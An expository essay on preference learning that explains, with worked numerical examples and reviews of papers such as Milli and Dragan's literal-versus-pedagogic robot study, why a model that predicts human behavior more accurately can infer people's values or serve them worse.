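# When Better Models of Human Behavior Make Preference Learning Worse

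## Predicting what people do and inferring what they want

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that tries to infer what people want from what they do. Film services apply it to viewing records, roboticists to demonstrations of a task, and chat assistant companies to ratings in which people mark which of two answers they prefer. A preference learner is a system that makes this kind of inference and then acts on it, for example by suggesting a film or taking over the task.

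A better model of human behavior often helps such a system. But researchers have also described cases where the model predicts behavior more accurately and the inferences or decisions based on it get worse. We call these cases reversals.

A model can predict what someone does and still be wrong about what they want. Suppose Bob is a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a treatment existed that worked for everyone. He may be in denial about what cigarettes do to his health, or he may expect to relapse whatever happens. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behavior accurately across a wide range of circumstances, including many hypothetical ones, but it may still be false. An assistant built on that theory would have reason to offer him cigarettes at odd moments. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, raise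 the same worry about someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. They note that a model that predicts this person's behavior well might fail to identify what the person values. Watching Bob for longer does not help much, because his smoking is consistent with all of these explanations. People who know Bob choose between them using what they know about addiction, which is hard to write down as a formal assumption.

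### From behavior to values to decisions

A preference learner has to predict behavior, infer values from behavior, and decide what to do. A behavior predictor, which models what people will do in a situation without reference to what they want, is enough for the first task. Inferring values requires an assumption about how what people want produces their behavior. This assumption is the link, or the "behavioural model" in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). The system uses the link to estimate a person's values from their behavior, then picks the action that scores best on that estimate.

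Many working systems never separate the three. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes how social media platforms rank posts using an algorithm's predictions of how a user will engage with each one. If a platform aims to satisfy its users, the link is the unstated assumption that people engage with what they like.

The most explicit treatment of the inference step is inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL. In ordinary reinforcement learning a programmer supplies a reward function, which is a numerical description of how good each outcome is, and an algorithm searches for behavior that earns a high score. IRL starts from the behavior and looks for the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its first formal statement in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where they assumed that the observed behavior was optimal. In the Bayesian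 version, the whole procedure fits on one line:

P(R | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | R) × P(R)

Here R is a candidate reward function, and the prior P(R) is how plausible it was before anyone watched the person. The link, P(behavior | R), is the probability that someone with the values R would have behaved as this person did. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the plausibility of R given the behavior. Any psychology in the system must be part of the link or the prior.

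Real people do not act perfectly on their values, so researchers usually allow for noise. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

P(a) ∝ exp(β R(a))

β sets how reliable the person is. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and when it is large, they pick the best option nearly every time. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) lists the most common links between preferences and behaviour as perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation, which is closely related to the Boltzmann rule. All three assume that people do what best satisfies their own preferences, with at most some noise.

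Suppose that Bob accepts nine out of ten cigarettes he is offered and that β is 1 (the numbers are invented). The Boltzmann rule then implies that Bob values smoking about 2.2 units (the natural logarithm of 9) more than abstaining, because with β fixed, the rule can explain his choices only by a difference in value.

### When the link is wrong

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. The Boltzmann link is misspecified for Bob because it cannot represent his craving, even if an engineer adjusts R and β until the model reproduces how often he smokes. More data does not fix this. Misspecification also differs from the ambiguity in IRL, where several reward functions would have produced the same behavior even with a perfect link.

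Skalse and Abate think some misspecification is unavoidable, except possibly in very narrow domains, because a complete account of how preferences produce behavior would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioral psychology. Researchers can make their models of behavior more realistic, for instance by allowing for people's attitudes to risk, but they cannot expect to make them complete. How much this matters depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants a machine to copy a skilled driver can accept a false account of the driver's motives as long as the machine copies well, but a false account is the main problem for someone who wants to serve the driver's interests.

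Simulations give some idea of how much a wrong model of behavior harms inference, because the experimenter sets the true reward function and can check the inferred one against it. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares two ways of inferring rewards from simulated people with various biases, using either the correct model of each bias or a model that treats everybody as Boltzmann-rational. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the biases themselves changed it. In one example, an agent on a grid heads for a nearby reward because it looks only a few steps ahead and doesn't see a more distant one. If the agent is assumed to be Boltzmann-rational, its path implies that the nearby reward cannot be much smaller than the distant one, when in fact it may be.

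### Two things "a better human model" can mean

A "better model of human behavior" can mean a better forecast of what people do given their situation, P(behavior | situation), or a better account of what people do given their situation and their values, P(behavior | situation, values). Only the second improves the modeled link between values and behavior.

The link in the example of Bob's nine cigarettes could also include a craving worth 4 units, which pulls him toward smoking whatever his values are. The same rate of nine in ten would then imply that smoking is worth 2.2 minus 4, or about −1.8, so Bob would be better off without it. Both links give the same prediction about the next cigarette, but they imply different answers about whether Bob wants it. Ten thousand more observations in the same setting would pin down the nine-in-ten rate very precisely but wouldn't help us choose between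 +2.2 and −1.8. We would have to learn the size of the craving some other way, perhaps from research on nicotine or by asking Bob.

Predictive accuracy is how well a model forecasts behavior, and inferential accuracy is how well the values inferred through the model match the person's actual values. Kleinberg et al. argue that more data can raise predictive accuracy without revealing more about anyone's mental state. They compare behavioral data to sonar, which records how long sound takes to return. Those times can be turned into a picture of the seabed only because we know the speed of sound in water from physics. Kleinberg et al. think clicks only seem more transparent than sonar pings.

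In their baseball example, the rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but umpires call something closer to an irregular oval, shorter and wider than the rule allows. A robot umpire trained on those calls would learn the oval, and better training would only make it reproduce the oval more exactly. An engineer who knew how umpires stray from the rule could use that knowledge as a link to work back from their calls to the rectangle.

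The two improvements overlap, which is partly why people confuse them. A link that includes Bob's craving should also predict his behavior better when conditions change, for example if a drug removed the craving. But people usually test a model on more behavior of the kind it was trained on, and the two links for Bob score the same on that test.

### Choices as evidence of wants

The simplest way to link behavior to preferences is to assume that people's choices show what they want, which economists call revealed preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. In its plainest form, the theory says that if someone picks X when Y was also on offer, X is at least as good as Y for that person. The theory can be tested because it rules out some patterns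 of choice. Someone who picks X over Y on one occasion should not pick Y over X on another.

Some economists still read the theory much as Samuelson did. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, whom the encyclopedia quotes, hold that "Standard economics does not address mental processes." Taken strictly, this view makes reversals very hard to describe, because if a preference is only a pattern of choice, a perfect forecast of Bob's choices contains everything there is to know about his preferences. According to the encyclopedia, most economists did not follow Samuelson that far. They treat preferences as states of mind, so a person's choices may not reflect them.

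The assumption still has attractions. The economist Bernheim traces it to three premises: that each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, that stable and coherent preferences govern those judgments, and that we choose so as to benefit ourselves. If these premises hold, an analyst can replace a hard question about value with an easier one about fact. To learn whether a salad or a sandwich would leave Norma better off, the analyst can find out which she would choose, without relying on anyone else's view of what is good for her. The analyst also doesn't have to run a survey, which matters a good deal to a company with billions of recorded clicks and comparatively few answers to questionnaires.

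Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, put the assumption into a formula. Let D(X) be the decision a person actually makes in circumstances X. Let D*(X) be the one they would make with all the information feasibly available at the time, a full understanding of the context and careful thought. The error is the difference:

ε(X) = D(X) − D*(X)

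Revealed preference assumes that the error term ε is zero, or too small to justify intervening. On this analysis, traditional recommender systems make a slightly weaker assumption, that people err but their errors average out to zero once the system has accounted for who they are and what they face. Bob's errors don't average out, and neither do those of the owner of Kleinberg et al.'s hypothetical "smart" pantry, which restocks whatever gets eaten. Ludwig and colleagues warn that when errors lean one way, predicting them more accurately may simply lead an algorithm to amplify them. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) likewise argue that modern algorithms are accurate but fail to reflect what users prefer because psychological biases shape the behavior the algorithms learn from.

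### Worse by what standard

In a reversal, preference learning can get worse by either of two measures. The inferred values can move further from the person's true values, or the system's decisions can lead to outcomes with lower utility. Utility here means how good an outcome is for the person by their own considered standard.

These measures usually rise and fall together, but not always. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study a person who is still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer trying one genre after another. They assume that the viewer's average shortfall from the best option shrinks toward zero over time. In the simplest setting, a system can then make good decisions using the crude assumption that the viewer values only whatever they chose last. The total shortfall from acting on that guess is hardly larger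 than the viewer's own. They also prove that no method can guarantee learning how much such a viewer values all the options, however long it watches. A system can therefore choose well for someone while being wrong about their values in general, though it may no longer choose well if their favorite option becomes unavailable.

The considered standard needs defending because it treats some of what people do as contrary to their preferences. Kleinberg et al. use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously. Ludwig and colleagues say much the same of D*, and add that it does not require foresight, since a sensible decision is still sensible if it turns out badly. They can point to a survey of Americans aged 60 to 79 in which more than half wished they had saved more earlier in life. For those people, past saving seems a poor guide to what they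 preferred.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, are not persuaded. They discuss an experiment in which students who already had a coffee mug named a median selling price of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and cash valued the mug at $3.12. The gap looks irrational, since both groups faced the same options. To decide which figure is the mistake, the analyst has to imagine a rational agent inside each student who knows what the mug is really worth, and they object that no psychology supports the existence of such an agent. They do accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity, because the options can be ranked objectively by price. No comparable ranking exists for mugs, or for apples against chocolate bars.

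The same doubt applies to Bob. Perhaps he does prefer to smoke and is wrong in thinking that he would rather not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be no easy way to determine what a person's ideally considered preferences would be. Ludwig and colleagues suggest a test, which they admit is imperfect. They would present the decision to a small random sample of users in new framings and treat a choice as considered if it stays the same. The mug prices would fail this test, and we still wouldn't know the right price.

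Bernheim takes a position between the two camps, and it is the most useful one for judging reversals. He doubts that "true preferences" already exist in our heads, and thinks we more probably form a judgment when we have to choose. He would still defer to people's choices except where they misunderstand what their options lead to. If the remaining choices conflict, he doesn't try to resolve the conflict. Someone who values an object at anything from $3 to $5, depending on how the question is asked, gains at least $3 and at most $5 from owning it, and the analysis doesn't narrow that range. On this view, Bob's denial about his health is a good reason to discount his smoking as evidence of what he wants. The case would be much harder if he understood the risks perfectly and smoked anyway, regretting each cigarette. We could then claim that a system had served him badly only if we took his regret,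 rather than his smoking, as evidence of what he wants.

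## Three ways a better prediction can produce a worse decision

A better forecast of behavior can lead to a worse decision in at least three ways, which the examples below illustrate with invented numbers. In each example, a news app tries to do what is best for a reader called Ana, using the simplest link between behavior and preferences, which is that people do what they want.

### Errors that cancel

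Suppose Ana wants to spend 30 minutes a day on the app but spends 60. The app creates a daily digest meant to be as long as she would like. Its link assumes that people use the app as much as they want to, so the forecast of her use serves as the estimate of how much she wants to use it.

At first the app has only a few days of data on Ana, so it averages her own 60 minutes with a typical user's 20 and forecasts 40. That is 20 minutes less than she will spend, but only 10 minutes more than she wants to. After a few months the app has enough data to rely on her record alone. It now correctly forecasts 60 minutes, and this makes the digest 30 minutes too long.

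Let g be the gap between what Ana does and what she wants (here 30), and let e be the error in the forecast (at first −20). The error in the estimate of what she wants is g + e. Better forecasting shrinks e to zero, so this error grows from 10 to 30.

Whether this does any harm depends on where the forecast started. If the app had begun by forecasting 90 minutes, improving to 60 would have cut its error about Ana's wants from 60 minutes to 30. The forecasts also have to lean one way. The average squared error over many days is

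average of (g + e)² = g² + 2g × (average of e) + average of e²

If overestimates and underestimates cancel out, e averages zero and the middle term disappears. Random errors of about 20 minutes then give 900 + 400 = 1,300, which falls to 900 as the forecasts become perfect. If the forecast is always 20 minutes too low, the total starts at 100 and rises to 900 as that error is removed. Averaging a person's record with everyone else's makes the forecast too low for anyone who uses the app more than most people do.

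### Learning the part of behavior that is not value

Now suppose the app has to recommend one of 100 articles. Let b be the time Ana would spend on an article, relative to the average article. It is the sum of the article's utility to her, u, and its temptation, t, which has nothing to do with how good the article is for her:

b = u + t

Across articles, u and t vary independently, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The app recommends the article with the highest predicted b.

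An early version of the predictor has learned only which articles serve Ana well, so its score is u. This score has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with her behavior. The highest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve is 2.51 on average, so that is the recommended article's mean utility.

A later version also accounts for lurid headlines and cliffhangers, and predicts b perfectly. The article it recommends has a mean b of 3.55, because b varies more widely than u. But u and t contribute equally to that total, so the mean utility is only 1.77. Ana spends more time on what the app recommends but gets about 30% less utility from it.

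The opposite can also happen. A predictor that started with temptation alone would have the same correlation of 0.71 with behavior, but its recommendations would have a mean utility of zero, no better than a random pick. Learning about u would then raise their mean utility to 1.77. The table includes two intermediate cases.

| What the score contains | Correlation with behavior | Mean utility of the recommended article |
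|---|---|---|
| u only | 0.71 | 2.51 |
| u plus half of t | 0.95 | 2.24 |
| u plus t | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| t plus half of u | 0.95 | 1.12 |
| t only | 0.71 | 0 |

The two predictors with a correlation of 0.95 would score the same on a test of predictive accuracy, though one is twice as useful to Ana as the other. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes a similar problem in evaluating predictive algorithms generally. Evaluators often cannot observe the outcome they care about, so they test the algorithm against a stand-in. They may then approve an algorithm that accurately predicts something it should not be predicting.

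### A link that points the wrong way

In the third example, the articles Ana would spend longest on tend to be slightly worse for her. The correlation between behavior and utility, ρ, is −0.2. We also assume that the predictor's score is related to utility only through behavior, so once we know what Ana will do, the score adds no information about what is good for her.

Put the score, behavior and utility on the same standard scale as before, and let r be the correlation between the score and behavior, which measures the predictor's accuracy. If the app picks the highest score out of n articles, that score averages e_n, the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. Ana's behavior toward the chosen article then averages r × e_n, and its utility averages

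ρ × r × e_n

With 100 articles, e_n is 2.51, and raising the accuracy from 0.3 to 0.9 lowers mean utility from −0.15 to −0.45. A random pick would average zero. With 1,000 articles, the best score averages 3.24, and mean utility at an accuracy of 0.9 falls to −0.58. If ρ were +0.2, the same gain in accuracy with 100 articles would raise mean utility from 0.15 to 0.45.

Accuracy is safest when the system predicts welfare itself. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, model an agency trying to find the people in greatest need. If it can screen a fifth of the population and is looking for the worst-off fifth, random selection finds 20% of them and perfect prediction finds them all. Better prediction never lowers that share in their model. They still conclude that screening more people usually does more good than a similar improvement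 in prediction, except when the predictor explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes.

A positive correlation between behavior and utility does not guarantee that accuracy helps. In the temptation example, that correlation was 0.71. For a predictor whose accuracy is also 0.71, the formula gives a mean utility of 1.25, but the two predictors with that accuracy produced mean utilities of 2.51 and 0. The formula fails there because each predictor's score contained information about utility, or about temptation, that behavior alone does not reveal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks from AI, notes more generally that a measure can correlate with a goal without being good to maximize, but that this does not make every such measure harmful.

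### Overfitting and bad intentions

None of these examples involves overfitting, which happens when a model learns the quirks of its training data and so predicts new behavior badly. If Ana was ill at home and read for 90 minutes a day during the week when the app collected its data, an overfitted model would forecast 90 minutes a day for the following week too. Engineers look for overfitting by testing a model on data it wasn't trained on. Ana's app would pass that test in all three examples, because its forecasts of new behavior improved. Collecting more data usually reduces overfitting, but in the digest example the extra data caused the harm.

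The designers of Ana's app also have the right goal, which is to find out what she wants. A company that maximizes engagement because it earns money by the minute might be pleased with a 60-minute digest, but it wouldn't have misunderstood Ana, since it was never trying to find out what she wanted.

Better information can hurt people when those acting on it have different aims. *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) gives an example in which one party decides how much to tell another, who then acts on their own preferences. The first party expects a payoff of about 0.71 from telling the other nothing and zero from telling them everything. Ana would have a similar reason to withhold information from the company. The remedy is different, though, because evidence that Ana wants only 30 minutes would lead a well-meaning designer to change the app, while the company would need some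 other reason to change its own.

### When better information cannot hurt

A better prediction cannot produce a worse decision on average if the system's likelihood, prior and objective are all correct and it chooses the best action given its beliefs. The likelihood is the link between preferences and behavior, and the objective is what the system tries to achieve for the person. Under these conditions, extra information cannot lower the decision's expected utility, as long as obtaining it does not itself reduce utility.

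This follows from a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. Ahmed and Salow explain the theorem in *Don't Look Now* with a bet that pays $1 if a horse called Red Rum wins and loses $1 otherwise. Suppose, to add some numbers, that Red Rum has an even chance of winning, so the bet is worth nothing on average. A tipster forecasts a win in half of the races, and Red Rum wins 70% of those races and 30% of the others. A bettor who listens to the tipster will bet only when the forecast is a win, and will gain an average of 40 cents per bet, or 20 cents per race.

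The proof generalizes this. Someone who looks first can choose differently depending on what they learn. They can also make the same choice whatever they learn, which is all that someone who doesn't look can do, so the best strategy with looking must be at least as good as the best without it. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives a similar result for prediction algorithms and notes that it holds only if users act optimally on the predictions.

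In preference learning, the person's values correspond to the race result, their behavior to the tip, and the system's action to the bet. The guarantee holds only on average. The bettor still loses three times in ten after a favorable tip, and a system with a perfect link will serve Ana worse on some days because of something it has learned about her.

Ahmed and Salow themselves think the theorem may be false in some cases. They imagine glancing at an unmarked clock whose hand can point in any of 60 directions. The glance narrows the direction down to three neighboring positions, with the true one in the middle, but you can't tell which three. If the hand is at 53, your evidence leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of those are even, so you bet on even and lose. You would lose the same way wherever the hand was. Their example depends on receiving evidence without knowing exactly what that evidence is,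 which seems a smaller worry for software that can read its own logs than for a person glancing at a clock.

The guarantee fails for Ana's app because its link is wrong. With a correct link, the app would subtract 30 minutes from its forecast of her use. In the example where popular articles are worse for her, it would recommend the article with the lowest score, and raising its accuracy from 0.3 to 0.9 would raise the mean utility from 0.15 to 0.45. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains that information cannot have a negative value to someone who uses it optimally, because they can always ignore it. For someone with a mistaken decision rule, the value to an optimal user is only an upper limit on what they can gain. Ana's app treats her use as what she wants, so it would follow its forecasts even when doing so harms her.

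The temptation example needs one more condition, because the theorem covers only information added to what the system already had. An app that knew u and t separately could rank articles by u and keep the mean utility at 2.51. But a forecast of b combines u and t, so if the app keeps only the forecast and discards what it knew about u, it loses information about what is good for Ana that even a correct link could not recover.

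A wrong prior can also undo the guarantee. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, gives an example of someone who responds to evidence too timidly. The person can take an action that gains 20 if some claim is true and loses 30 if it is false, so the action is worthwhile only if the claim is more than 60% likely. They start at 50%, and after any evidence they move only halfway to the probability that the evidence supports. Now compare two sources of evidence:

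- The coarse source supports a probability of either 0 or 75%. When it supports 75%, the person moves to 62.5% and rightly acts. The average payoff is 5.
- The finer source supports 0, 62.5% or 87.5%, each a third of the time. When it supports 62.5%, the person moves only to about 56% and wrongly holds back. The average payoff is 4.58.

Someone who updated correctly would average 5 with either source. Whitmeyer also proves something close to a converse of the guarantee. If a rule distorts the correct beliefs in the same way whatever the source of the evidence, and there are more than two possibilities, the rule will do strictly worse with better information in at least one decision. A wrong prior distorts beliefs in this way, so getting the link right is not enough to rule out reversals. The proof shows only that such a decision exists, not how often one would come up.

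Designers who cannot settle on one prior sometimes use a set of priors and choose the action with the best guaranteed result. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that free information can then be harmful if the system has to act on it, but not if the system is allowed to use a policy that ignores it.

### The theory of the second best

*Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) proves that, for agents who learn about their surroundings as they act, a correct model is never worse than a wrong one. But if Skalse and Abate are right that some misspecification is nearly always unavoidable, designers usually have to choose between two wrong models, and removing one error from a model that has several may not improve it.

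Economists describe this problem with the theory of the second best, from a 1956 article by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster. An economy has to meet several conditions to be as efficient as possible. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if it cannot meet one of them, meeting the others is in general no longer desirable. Removing one distortion while another remains can therefore lower welfare.

Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, recalls an example from the original article. A small country makes one good, imports two others, and charges the same tariff on both imports, so people buy too much of the domestic good and too little of the imports. Suppose the government can change the tariff on only one import. Abolishing it would draw buyers away from the domestic good, which helps, but it might also draw them away from the other import,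 which they already buy too little of. If the import whose tariff can change is a substitute for both of the other goods, its best tariff is above zero but below the tariff on the other import. In Lipsey's view, removing a distortion is certain to help only in an "imaginary one-distortion world."

The argument applies beyond markets. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, shows that the theorem is a result about maximization in general, which Lipsey and Lancaster had mentioned only in a footnote. *The Epistemology of Second Best* extends the reasoning to the pursuit of knowledge. It also applies to Ana's app, where the digest has errors in both the forecast and the link. As long as the link error stays at 30 minutes, the best forecast is 30 minutes too low.

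The theorem has an exception, which Wiens calls separability. Roughly, it applies when the parts of a problem don't interact, so that improving one part doesn't change what is best for the others. Ana's case is separable on average when the forecast errors are random, because the squared errors add up and reducing either one helps. Lipsey knows of few, if any, demonstrated cases of separability in real economies. Separability may be more common in preference learning, where some forecast errors are random, but the errors from averaging Ana's record with other people's are not random. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, adds that the theorem concerns the ratios at which good things trade off against each other. It does not show that getting closer to an ideal is generally a mistake.

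People's own biases can offset each other, as the app's errors can. Besharov (2004), in *Second‐Best Considerations in Correcting Cognitive Biases*, argues that if we know about only some of a person's biases, correcting all of those could still leave the person worse off. For example, overconfidence may be what gets a friend with weak willpower to start difficult projects. Besharov also mentions a suggestion that people who tend to save too little may make up for it by overestimating how much they will need in retirement.

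We can't tell from the theory whether removing a particular distortion will help or hurt. Two studies of health insurance looked at inertia, people's tendency to stay in their current plan even when a better one is available. In *Adverse Selection and Switching Costs in Health Insurance Markets*, Handel (2011) estimated that information nudging people toward better choices would leave them better off if prices stayed fixed. But once prices adjusted to who had chosen which plan, the nudge would double the welfare loss from adverse selection, which arises when people's health risks affect which plans they choose. *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* studied California's insurance exchange, where four firms dominate the market. Eliminating inertia would worsen adverse selection there too, but it would also weaken the insurers' power over prices. Average premiums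 would fall by 13.2%, and welfare would rise by $902 per person a year.

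## A robot that predicted its teachers better and understood them no better

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) tested a "robot", a program that watches people move around a grid, with a better model of how people's goals produce their behavior. The model predicted people's moves much better once their goals were known, but the robot's guesses about those goals did not improve. The paper also constructs a small example in which the better predictor makes worse inferences. These results are more surprising than the finding that better forecasts could mislead Ana's app, which forecast what she would do without considering what she wanted. A better model of how goals produce behavior should help a robot infer goals from behavior.

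### Doing a task and teaching it

People may behave differently when they know that a robot is learning from them. In Milli and Dragan's illustration, a robot knows that people are allowed to walk on the pavement but not whether they are allowed to walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, someone who only wants to reach their destination is equally likely to take either route, but someone who also wants to teach the robot always takes the grass, because that shows the robot that it is allowed.

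Milli and Dragan call the first person a literal human, who pursues the goal, and the second a pedagogic human, who also tries to teach the robot what the goal is. A literal robot assumes the human is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the human is pedagogic. Some researchers call the pedagogic robot "pragmatic."

Suppose both robots start out thinking that the grass is equally likely to be fine or off limits, and then see someone take the pavement. A literal human would take the pavement half the time if the grass were fine and always if it were off limits, so the literal robot puts the chance that the grass is fine at one in three. The pedagogic robot puts it at zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were fine. If the person was only walking somewhere, the pedagogic robot has become certain on weak evidence. A literal robot watching a teacher learns less than it could.

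### A ranking in three lines

To find out which mistake is worse, Milli and Dragan treat the human and the robot as players in a game with a shared payoff, which can be the reward the pair collects or the accuracy of the robot's inference. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a shared-payoff game in which only the human knows the reward function.

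Let U(H, R) be the payoff when a human with strategy H works with a robot with strategy R. H0 and R0 are the literal human and robot, and H1 and R1 are the pedagogic ones. The proof needs two assumptions. Each robot responds in the best possible way to the human it assumes, and the pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does. The pedagogic human doesn't have to be a perfect teacher. The ranking is then

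U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

and each inequality takes one line to prove:

1. R1 is the best response to H1, so U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0).
2. H1 does at least as well as H0 with R0, so U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0).
3. R0 is the best response to H0, so U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1).

Of the two mismatched pairs, a literal robot with a pedagogic human comes second overall, and a pedagogic robot with a literal human comes last. The order of these two never reverses, whatever the task. Milli and Dragan take this as a reason to think it is safer for a robot to assume that the human is literal.

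The literal robot is safer in the sense that its worst payoff, U(H0, R0), is at least as high as the pedagogic robot's worst, U(H0, R1). But a designer can't choose the human, so the better robot depends on how real people teach and on the size of the loss from a wrong choice, which the ranking doesn't show. Suppose the four payoffs, in order, are 100, 70, 69 and 68. Choosing the literal robot loses 30 points if the human is pedagogic, while choosing the pedagogic robot loses only 1 if the human is literal. A designer who thought both kinds of human equally likely would expect an average of 84 from the pedagogic robot and 69.5 from the literal one.

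### The robots and the real teachers

Milli and Dragan tested the robots on human demonstrations from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016). Ho and colleagues recruited 60 participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and excluded two because of missing data. Each participant moved across a grid to a yellow goal tile worth 10 points. Some of the other tiles were orange, purple or cyan, and each of these colors was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points). This gave 2³ = 8 possible reward functions, and every participant played a round with each.

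All participants knew which colors were safe. Half only had to collect points. The other half also learned that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. These teachers visited a wider variety of safe colors and often looped back over tiles they had already crossed. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the other group. Teaching didn't noticeably reduce their own scores.

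Milli and Dragan's literal model of these people is the Boltzmann rule, applied to the long-run value of each move. Their pedagogic model uses the same rule but changes the reward for each move:

r′ = r + κ × (increase in the literal robot's belief in the true reward function)

Here r is the ordinary reward and κ sets how much the person cares about teaching. Each robot starts by giving the eight reward functions equal probability, updates those probabilities after every move, and finally guesses the most probable one. Its accuracy is the share of guesses that are right.

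As the ranking implied, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. The ranking also implied that the pedagogic robot would do better than the literal robot with teachers, but it did slightly worse. This difference was not statistically significant, so the two may be equally good with teachers. Even a tie would be puzzling, because the pedagogic model predicted the teachers' moves better than the literal model.

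The pedagogic robot did outperform the literal one when Milli and Dragan replaced the real teachers with simulated ones that followed the pedagogic model exactly. The real teachers must have departed from that model in ways that hurt the pedagogic robot more than the literal one.

### Teachers who were partly literal

Milli and Dragan suspected that some of the people they had counted as teachers were teaching only some of the time, or not at all. They checked which model fitted each participant better. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were only collecting points, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the teachers. In a simulation where 70% of teachers followed the pedagogic model and the rest followed the literal one, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

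They also tried a model in which the same person switches between the two ways of acting. At each move, the person follows the pedagogic model with probability α and the literal model otherwise:

P(move) = α × P_pedagogic(move) + (1 − α) × P_literal(move)

The best single value of α for the teachers was 0.5. This mixture predicted their moves far better than either model alone, as did mixtures with α as low as 0.01 or as high as 0.99.

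Such a small change can have a large effect because the measure of fit multiplies the probabilities of all the moves, so a single move that is nearly impossible under a model can ruin its score. Suppose a move has a probability of one in a million under the literal model and one half under the pedagogic model. Mixing 1% of the pedagogic model into the literal model raises the move's probability to about one in 200, which is 5,000 times higher.

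Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot this mixture as its link, but its inferences about the real teachers got no better. One possible reason is that the robot learns from a move only by comparing how probable the move is under each reward function. If the old model treated a move as nearly impossible under all eight, a mixture could make it 5,000 times more probable under each without changing the comparison.

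The teachers also differed from each other. The pedagogic robot was right 97% of the time when every simulated teacher had an α of 0.5, but only 90% of the time when each had the α that best fitted a real participant. At 90% it would still have beaten the literal robot, so partly literal teaching explains only some of the shortfall. Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to departures from the model that they could not identify. These departures affect the literal robot less, which they consider the stronger reason to prefer it.

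### Nine observations and two models

Neither experimental comparison clearly shows a reversal, in which the model that predicts teachers better does worse at inference. The pedagogic model predicted teachers better than the literal one, but its disadvantage in inference could have been due to chance. The mixture predicted them better still, but inference stayed roughly the same. Milli and Dragan constructed an example of an actual reversal, with two possible reward functions, θ1 and θ2, and three possible behaviors, x1, x2 and x3.

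| Reward function | Behavior | Times observed | Probability in model 1 | Probability in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ1 | x1 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| θ1 | x2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| θ1 | x3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| θ2 | x1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| θ2 | x2 | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| θ2 | x3 | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The predictive likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to the observed behaviors when we already know the reward function behind each one. Multiplying over the nine observations gives

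- (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³ ≈ 0.0033 for model 1
- (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ ≈ 0.0008 for model 2

so model 1 is four times better.

The inferential likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to the true reward functions when it is inverted with Bayes' rule. Milli and Dragan use a uniform prior, so θ1 and θ2 start with a probability of 1/2 each. In both models, x1 can come only from θ1 and x3 only from θ2, so the models differ only on the three observations of x2. In model 1, x2 is equally probable under both reward functions, so the true one gets a probability of 1/2 each time, and the product is 1/8, or 0.125. In model 2, x2 is twice as probable under θ2 as under θ1, so θ2 gets 2/3 and θ1 gets 1/3. The true reward function was θ2 twice and θ1 once, so the product is (1/3) × (2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148. Model 2 therefore infers the reward function better than model 1, even though it predicts behavior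 worse.

The paper prints this last product as (1/3) × (2/3)³, which equals 8/81, or about 0.099. That value would make model 2 worse at both tasks and contradict the claim. The exponent appears to be a mistake, because only two of the three x2 observations came from θ2.

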